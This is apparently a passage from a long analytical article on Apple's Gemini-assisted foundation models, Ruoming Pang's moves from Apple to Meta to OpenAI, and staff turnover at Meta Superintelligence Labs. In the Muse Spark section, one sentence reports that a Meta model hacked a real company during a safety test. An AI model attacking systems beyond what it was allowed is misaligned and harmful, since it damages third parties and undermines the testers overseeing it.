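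Apple also published results from its own human graders, who preferred AFM 3 Cloud to the 2025 server model on 64.7% of text prompts, preferred the older model on 8.7%, and called the rest ties. The small on-device model improved less. Graders preferred the new version on 45.6% of prompts and its predecessor on 23.3%. These are large gains over the models Pang's team had built. But Apple compared the new models only with its own older ones, so the figures can't be used to judge whether it had caught up with its competitors. It promised to publish benchmarks in a technical report later that summer.

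### What came from Google

At a press briefing on launch day, Subramanya said that Apple had trained the first four models on proprietary data and "refined" them using outputs from Google's best Gemini models, according to the transcript in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI*. MacRumors concluded that Google's part was distillation, which would mean that Apple's models contain none of Gemini's weights. MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quotes that article and emphasises Apple's independence more strongly in its headline.

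Federighi's denials were narrower. He said Apple used none of "the Google Assistant", meaning Google's product, and none of its app code or search engine. Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "We use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers". That would still be true if Google had built a version of Gemini for Apple alone.

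Cloud Pro could be such a model. Subramanya described how Apple had trained the other four models, but about Cloud Pro he said only that its quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models". State of AI, an investor-run site, reports that Apple is paying for a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, eight times Bloomberg's figure for Apple's earlier cloud model. In its post, Apple doesn't say how large Cloud Pro is or where its weights came from.

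Simon found one trace of Google in Core Advanced. The model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, has the same vocabulary of 262,144 entries as Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. Apple would have inherited that vocabulary if it had started from a Google model. But it might also have adopted it to make distillation easier, because a student model can be trained more directly on its teacher's predictions if both use the same tokens. The shared vocabulary is good evidence of close technical cooperation, but it does not show that Apple's models contain Google's weights.

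### Apple's AI strategy in late 2026

Apple scheduled the new features for autumn 2026, with Siri AI to follow as an English-language beta later that year. It would not initially offer Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, or any of the new AI features in China. By October, Core Advanced was running on Macs, where it also supplied Siri's new voices.

Apple kept looking for outside help, even with on-device models, its speciality. According to MacDailyNews' *Apple eyes PrismML to run huge AI models directly on iPhone* (2026), The Information reported in July that Apple was in talks with PrismML, a start-up that claimed a breakthrough in running very large models on iPhones. Such talks often come to nothing, and a company with a strong team may still want to buy a good technique.

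By November, John Ternus was Apple's chief executive. He reportedly pressed Federighi in a private meeting for a more ambitious AI plan, while Mike Rockwell, the head of Siri engineering, was considering his future (Levytam, 2026, *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans*). That month or shortly before, Apple also cut jobs in the Siri group. The cuts affected people who worked on older infrastructure and spared those working on newer AI systems, according to Levytam (2026, *Apple Reportedly Cuts Siri Jobs Tied to Older Infrastructure*).

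### Whether Pang's exit led Apple to Google

Storyboard18 wrote that others had described Pang's exit as a turning point for morale. The exit cannot by itself explain Apple's agreement with Google, because Apple was already testing outside models for Siri before the news about Pang broke. The team was also at full strength, with Pang in charge, when it built Apple's 2025 server model, which trailed its rivals.

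Gurman later explained the decision without mentioning the departures. He wrote that Federighi, who took charge of AI strategy around the time Cook lost confidence in Giannandrea, had concluded that Apple would be better off for now partnering with Google than relying only on its own models. It was not an ideal outcome, he wrote, "but it was the only viable one". The newsletter writer Parekh reproduces the passage in *AI*.

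Apple was testing outside models but had made no final decision to use one by the end of July 2025. By late 2025 it was close to a deal with Google. In between, Apple lost several more of the people it would have needed to make its own model good enough, including Lee, who knew the training software as well as anyone.

The departures may have affected the choice by slowing work on Apple's own model when Apple had promised the new Siri for 2026 and needed to avoid another delay. They may also have made Federighi less confident that the team could deliver, whatever its current results. State of AI writes that Apple's models were not ready in time, which is consistent with both explanations, but the models might have been late even if nobody had left.

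The last possibility seems the most likely. To be chosen for Siri, Apple's server model would have needed to catch up with the best models from much larger efforts within about half a year. Dittmar and colleagues found that it was still far behind them that winter. Ten experienced people might have narrowed the gap, but the 2025 results give little reason to think they would have closed it. Apple was already leaning towards its decision, and the exits probably made that decision easier to reach and harder to reverse.

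The tests of outside models had themselves already hurt morale on the team. 9to5Mac warned in August 2025 of a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which researchers leave because they think Apple is behind and Apple then lacks the people it needs to catch up. The four exits reported on 30 January 2026 came too late to have caused the agreement, since Bloomberg had reported in late 2025 that the companies were close to a deal.

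### What Apple gave up

One argument that Apple lost little is that Gemini reportedly costs it $1 billion a year, about 1.5% of what Meta planned to spend on data centres and other capital projects in 2025. In return, Apple got help with all five of its new models, one of which is about as good as Google's best, according to Subramanya. Apple did not have to win a bidding war for researchers or risk billions on training runs that might fail.

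Apple also kept control of much of the system around the models. Its software decides whether a request stays on the device or goes to a server, and which of the user's messages or photos the model may see. If Google raised its price or fell behind, Apple could try to run the same assistant on another company's model. AppleInsider argued in summer 2025 that losing four researchers to Meta was a problem but "not a major crisis", because Apple could hire others. In November 2026, AppleInsider's *Apple leadership may have differing views on AI strategy* said Apple had apparently kept to the strategy Giannandrea set nearly a decade earlier, despite reports of internal battles.

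AppleInsider also acknowledged in its first article that Apple had lost institutional knowledge, and the case against buying depends largely on this loss. A new recruit can read the AXLearn code but may not know which ideas the team tried and dropped, or why a training run failed. Some of the best replacements will also prefer a company that builds its most capable model itself.

Apple also depends on Google for distillation. It refined four of its five models on Gemini's outputs and will need a replacement for them if the agreement ends. It could find another supplier or train its own very large model as the teacher, but training one requires the people and experience Apple has been losing. Google also makes Android, the main competitor to the iPhone's software, and will know how badly Apple needs Gemini when the two companies negotiate again.

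The $1 billion fee would also have covered 20 people on terms like those Apple refused to match for Pang, at $50 million a year each. That is twice the number known for certain to have left the team. The comparison makes matching such offers look better than it was, because Apple would have had to raise pay for many others too, and the money would not have bought any computing power or a finished model.

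The 2026 models are evidence that Apple can still build its own. Apple refined the parallel-track design, scaled up its training and made a 20-billion-parameter model run on a phone, which it could hardly have done without that ability. But it has never publicly shown that it can build a frontier model alone, even under Pang. It gave up a chance to learn how, and it has less reason to try with each generation of models that it refines with Gemini.

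## What followed at Meta, and Pang's move to OpenAI

Pang worked at Meta for about seven months, and neither he nor the company has said much publicly about what he did there. Press reports describe the job in a sentence or two. More information is available about the models MSL released after he left and the arrivals and departures of its other recruits.

### Pang's work at MSL

Pang oversaw AI infrastructure for MSL, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*, citing The Information. The Org lists him as an AI research scientist working on superintelligence, a broad title that could fit almost any senior technical job in the division.

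At a lab that trains large models, infrastructure means the systems that keep thousands of chips working on one model for weeks. A scheduler determines which team's jobs run and on which machines. When possible, it places the parts of a large job close together on the network, because they exchange data constantly. Training software such as Apple's AXLearn divides the work among the chips and recovers the run when machines break. Engineers choose how often to save the model's state, since each save takes time but longer gaps between saves mean more lost work when something breaks.

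At any given failure rate, a run wastes more of its time on breakdowns as it uses more chips. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a chip fails on average once in five years, or 43,800 hours. A run on 8,192 chips would have a failure about every five hours, and a run on 32,768 chips would have one every 80 minutes. If each failure wastes 21 minutes, as in the Apple job that Lee and colleagues described, the smaller run loses about 6% of its time and the larger one more than a fifth. Halving the time lost to each failure on the larger run would add as much computing as about 3,000 extra chips. Meta was planning clusters of a gigawatt and more, enough to power hundreds of thousands of chips.

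It is less clear where Pang's job sat in the organisation. Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring* reports that Meta divided MSL into four groups in August 2025, its fourth AI restructuring in six months by The Information's count. *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Field, 2025) quotes Alexandr Wang's memo describing the groups. TBD Lab, short for "to be determined", would be "a small team focused on training and scaling large models". The research group FAIR would supply ideas for TBD Lab's training runs, and a products group would bring research closer to Meta's apps. The fourth group, MSL Infra, would build chip clusters, data systems and developer tools for AI work across the company.

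Pang's reported duties sound like those of MSL Infra, but Aparna Ramani, a Meta vice president, ran that group. The Information expected Pang to be one of the leads in TBD Lab, along with Jack Rae, Jiahui Yu, Hongyu Ren and Pei Sun. Both reports could be right if Pang ran the training systems for TBD Lab's own models while Ramani's group supplied clusters and tools to everyone. Or he may have changed jobs after August.

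*Alexandr Wang on Meta*, SuanNi's undated summary of an interview with Wang, adds a third name, putting Daniel Gross in charge of compute infrastructure. The summary was online by June 2026. "Compute infrastructure" often refers to obtaining chips and data-centre capacity, which is different work from writing the software that trains a model.

Wallstreetcn's *14 billion yuan can't keep him!* (2026) more specifically describes Pang as building language models with hundreds of billions of parameters and the software to train them across many machines, but gives no source. CRN's *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (2026) wrongly calls him the head of MSL, a job Wang held throughout.

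Meta was also losing experienced staff when Pang started. Business Insider reported, according to TipRanks, that at least eight employees left MSL in its first two months, most of them veterans who had helped develop core AI infrastructure. A Meta spokesperson said that "some attrition is normal for any organization of this size".

### The move to OpenAI

The Information reported on 25 February 2026 that OpenAI had hired Pang, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed it to the outlet. Neither OpenAI nor Meta immediately responded to Reuters. Business Today reported that Pang had left Meta the week before and joined OpenAI that same week. OpenAI's confirmation made the initial evidence for this move stronger than it had been for his move to Meta, which Bloomberg first reported from unnamed sources.

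The Information reported that OpenAI had recruited Pang aggressively for several months. He had been at Meta for only seven months, so OpenAI probably first approached him within about his first four months there.

Before leaving Meta, Pang reportedly told colleagues that he was content there and that the company's infrastructure was sound. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* (2026) relays the remark from The Information but does not quote him or say when he spoke. People who are about to leave tend to say polite things to colleagues, and he may have said it before he had decided to go. If he meant it, he did not leave because he was unhappy, and OpenAI must have offered something he wanted more. A person who likes building systems might also see less left to do once they work well. Pang has not explained the move.

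Money may have been one reason for the move. Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not disclosed his pay, title or duties. Observer guessed that the package was substantial because OpenAI had courted him for so long. It also cited a Wall Street Journal figure of roughly $1.5 million a year in salary and equity for OpenAI employees. That is about 3% of the $50 million a year that Pang's Meta package would have averaged over four years, so he either got far more than a typical OpenAI employee or took a large pay cut.

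He also gave up any Meta shares that had not vested. Outlook Business and Wallstreetcn both report that the package depended on milestones, but neither names one. If those milestones looked hard to reach, he had less to lose by leaving. Meanwhile, OpenAI's shares were becoming more attractive. Fortune (2026) reported in January, a month before Pang moved, that OpenAI had talked about going public within a year or two, which would let employees sell their stock.

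CRN lists Pang as a member of OpenAI's technical staff without an official title and expects him to work on foundation models and superintelligence research. OpenAI uses "technical staff" for many of its researchers and engineers, so the term reveals little about his seniority. He does not run OpenAI's computing infrastructure. Morris reports in *OpenAI Promotes Compute Infrastructure Leader to CTO Role* that Uday Ruddarraju, who came from Elon Musk's company xAI in July 2025, led it for a year and then became chief technology officer for compute. Pang has barely appeared in the news since his move to OpenAI, and no report credits him with any part of a model that OpenAI released in 2026.

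### The Muse Spark models

Meta released Muse Spark, its first model since hiring Wang, on 8 April 2026, about seven weeks after Pang left. In *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, Kahn (2026) called it a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar spending on AI. An update, Muse Spark 1.1, followed in July. TNW's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back* calls Muse Image, also released in July, the first model under Wang, but Kahn reported Muse Spark's release on the day it happened, three months before Muse Image came out.

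Meta turned away from open models such as Llama after investing in Scale AI, according to Fortune's (2026) report on Muse Spark 1.1. One theory is that Pang left Apple because Craig Federighi refused to let Pang's team release its models. If Pang chose Meta for its openness, he joined shortly before the company moved away from open models.

The accusations over Llama 4's benchmarks give outsiders reason to be careful with Meta's own test results. Fortune recalled that a Meta executive, who has since left, denied in April 2025 that the company had trained on test questions.

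Other evidence about the Muse models is mixed. TNW reported that Muse Spark had hacked a real company during a safety test, and that Meta was paying Microsoft hundreds of millions of dollars a year to rent AI models. The payments suggest that Meta's models did not yet meet all its needs, though a company might also rent for other good reasons, such as a shortage of its own chips. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. In October, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

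### Whether the hire paid off

Press reports credit Muse Spark to Wang's lab as a whole, and no source has tied any part of it to Pang. He still likely contributed, given the dates. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and refining and testing it takes more time. Meta probably did much of that work before mid-February, while Pang was overseeing the infrastructure. But someone else might have done his job equally well, and a successful launch is weak evidence that the training went smoothly. Figures such as the share of time that Meta's chips spent on useful work would be better evidence. Apple published that number for its 2025 server model, but Meta has published nothing similar for Muse Spark.

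Meta keeps its infrastructure after Pang leaves, including the scheduler and recovery software, and other engineers can maintain it. The company loses his judgement about what to build next, which OpenAI gains along with his experience of how a competitor trains its models.

His early exit also reduced what Meta paid, because he lost any shares that had not vested. If the infrastructure was in good shape, Meta got useful work for a fraction of the reported $200 million, but the only evidence of its condition is a second-hand remark by Pang, who built it. Wallstreetcn's headline says that 14 billion yuan could not keep him. That figure is ten times too high, as the article itself converts the $200 million to about 1.4 billion yuan.

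Pang did not stay for the several years Meta had planned. Meta kept recruiting people with related experience. In April 2026 three leaders of OpenAI's computing organisation agreed to join, including Peter Hoeschele, who had played a critical role in its Stargate data-centre project, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026). They had worked on obtaining computing capacity, so they were not obvious replacements for Pang.

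### Who left MSL

Exits from MSL made headlines from its second month, but many of the people involved were not among the expensive recruits of 2025. Meta told Field at the end of August that only one active member of TBD Lab had left by then, Ethan Knight, who had stayed for less than a month. It said that Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, whose exits the press had also reported, had never started in the lab. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) took this to mean that the two had belonged to the larger division, and dismissed the distinction as "PR hair-splitting". Observer's account supports Field's on Verma, saying that he backed out before joining.

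Several people left around the time Pang did. Mat Velloso, who had come from Google DeepMind in July 2025 to lead products for developers, announced his exit the same month as Pang. So did Russ Salakhutdinov, a vice president of generative AI research who had been at Meta for two years. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had left at the end of 2025 after more than a decade, and publicly criticised Wang's lack of research experience. Outlook Business and Wallstreetcn describe these departures as a wave, but only Pang and Velloso had joined in 2025. LeCun's complaint was about who ran the division, which higher pay for newcomers would hardly have addressed.

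Jiahui Yu, one of the four OpenAI researchers who signed with Meta in June 2025, left in August 2026. Andrew Tulloch left in September, less than a year after he joined. The Wall Street Journal reported that he was going to Anthropic, but neither company had confirmed this when TNW published *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*. According to Semafor, Tulloch waited to leave until Meta had launched Muse. He may have wanted to finish the project, or some of his pay may have depended on it, but no outlet had reported his reasons.

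Meta hired more than 50 specialists over the summer of 2025, according to The American Bazaar. Wallstreetcn mentions a list of 44 team members, nearly 40% of them from OpenAI, that a venture capitalist said he got from an anonymous Meta employee that July. Four of the summer's recruits, Knight, Pang, Velloso and Yu, are known to have left within about 14 months, which is less than 8% of The American Bazaar's count. The true share is probably higher, because reporters would have missed some departures by less famous people.

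### The people named in Zuckerberg's memo

The 13 newcomers named in Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June 2025 are a fairer sample, because he listed them before anyone could know who would stay. They are Wang, Nat Friedman and the 11 technical recruits. The table gives the latest evidence for each.

| Name | Previous work | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandr Wang | Scale AI | Led TBD Lab in September 2026 |
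| Nat Friedman | GitHub | Led products and applied research in SuanNi's summary, online by June 2026 |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | Chief scientist in the same summary |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | Left in August 2026 |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | Expected to be a TBD Lab lead in August 2025 |
| Jack Rae | Google | Expected to be a TBD Lab lead in August 2025 |
| Pei Sun | Google | Expected to be a TBD Lab lead in August 2025 |
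| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | The June 2025 memo |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | The June 2025 memo |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | The June 2025 memo |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | The June 2025 memo |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | The June 2025 memo |
| Johan Schalkwyk | Google, then Sesame | The June 2025 memo |

Evidence from 2026 indicates that three of the 13 stayed and one left. Meta has therefore kept between 23% of the group, if all the others have left, and 92%, if none of them have. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because reporters and hobbyists watch these people closely, and the exit of someone on Zuckerberg's own list would have been news. TNW reported that an anonymous account on X announced one researcher's move to Meta in August 2026 before any newsroom did. The lack of reported exits is weaker evidence for the less prominent researchers, and people sometimes leave long before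 they update their profiles.

Zhao stayed at Meta but may have come close to leaving. Zuckerberg made him chief scientist in July 2025, writing that he had been "our lead scientist from day one", according to Fortune (2025). A month later, the Financial Times reported that Zhao had threatened to leave, The Decoder wrote. If he made the threat before the promotion, the title may have helped to keep him, which would show that Meta had more than money to offer.

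The cases of Friedman and Wang are weak evidence of how pay affects researchers, because they run the organisation and Meta made large deals for their businesses. Of the 11 technical recruits, the evidence from 2026 covers only Zhao, who was still chief scientist, and Yu, who left in August.

### Attracting people and keeping them

High pay clearly helped Meta recruit. Within weeks it hired dozens of specialists from companies that were ahead of it in AI, when its own latest model had disappointed. Computing power and Zuckerberg's personal attention also helped. Outlook Business reported that he hosted candidates at his homes in Silicon Valley and Lake Tahoe. But Meta already had plenty of computing power, and Zuckerberg could already host candidates, in the years when researchers were leaving the Llama team, so the main change was the size of the offers.

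Meta kept attracting recruits after the first rush. Of the founding group of Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's start-up, five people had gone to Meta by April 2026, three had returned to OpenAI and one had joined xAI, according to TNW (2026). In August Luke Metz left OpenAI to work under Wang at MSL, according to a source familiar with the matter (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). No one has reported Metz's pay, so his move cannot confidently be attributed to money.

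AI staff told Field that some people had turned Meta down despite the pay, even for jobs at TBD Lab, because they wanted an employer whose values matched their own.

Keeping a researcher is a different problem from hiring one, because the company has to beat every later offer after the researcher has already collected some of the money. Terms that attract recruits can make this harder. Fortune reported in January that Google and Meta had given AI researchers large stock packages with accelerated vesting, which let them turn shares into cash, sometimes within months. That appeals to a researcher choosing between Meta and a start-up, but once the shares have vested, they are no reason to stay. Slower vesting would keep people longer but attract fewer of them.

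Competitors can also offer high pay. TNW reported that Anthropic had the highest salaries in the industry by August 2026, a month before Tulloch's reported move there. Metz went from Thinking Machines back to OpenAI in January 2026 and on to Meta seven months later, without publicly explaining either move. His second stay at OpenAI was about as long as Pang's stay at Meta. Some people on X joked about six-month vesting and new contracts every quarter, but nobody has reported what Metz gave up by leaving.

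These moves make it hard to blame Meta's exits on how it paid researchers. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that the departures from Thinking Machines in January "have more to do with money than otherwise", and most of the people in that article were going to OpenAI. Google lost its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other senior researchers to a new company in August, according to TNW. If researchers everywhere were changing jobs more often, Meta might have lost Pang, Yu and Tulloch at any salary, or lost more people without the large packages. Testing this would require data on how long similar researchers stayed at several labs and what they were paid, which the labs do not publish.
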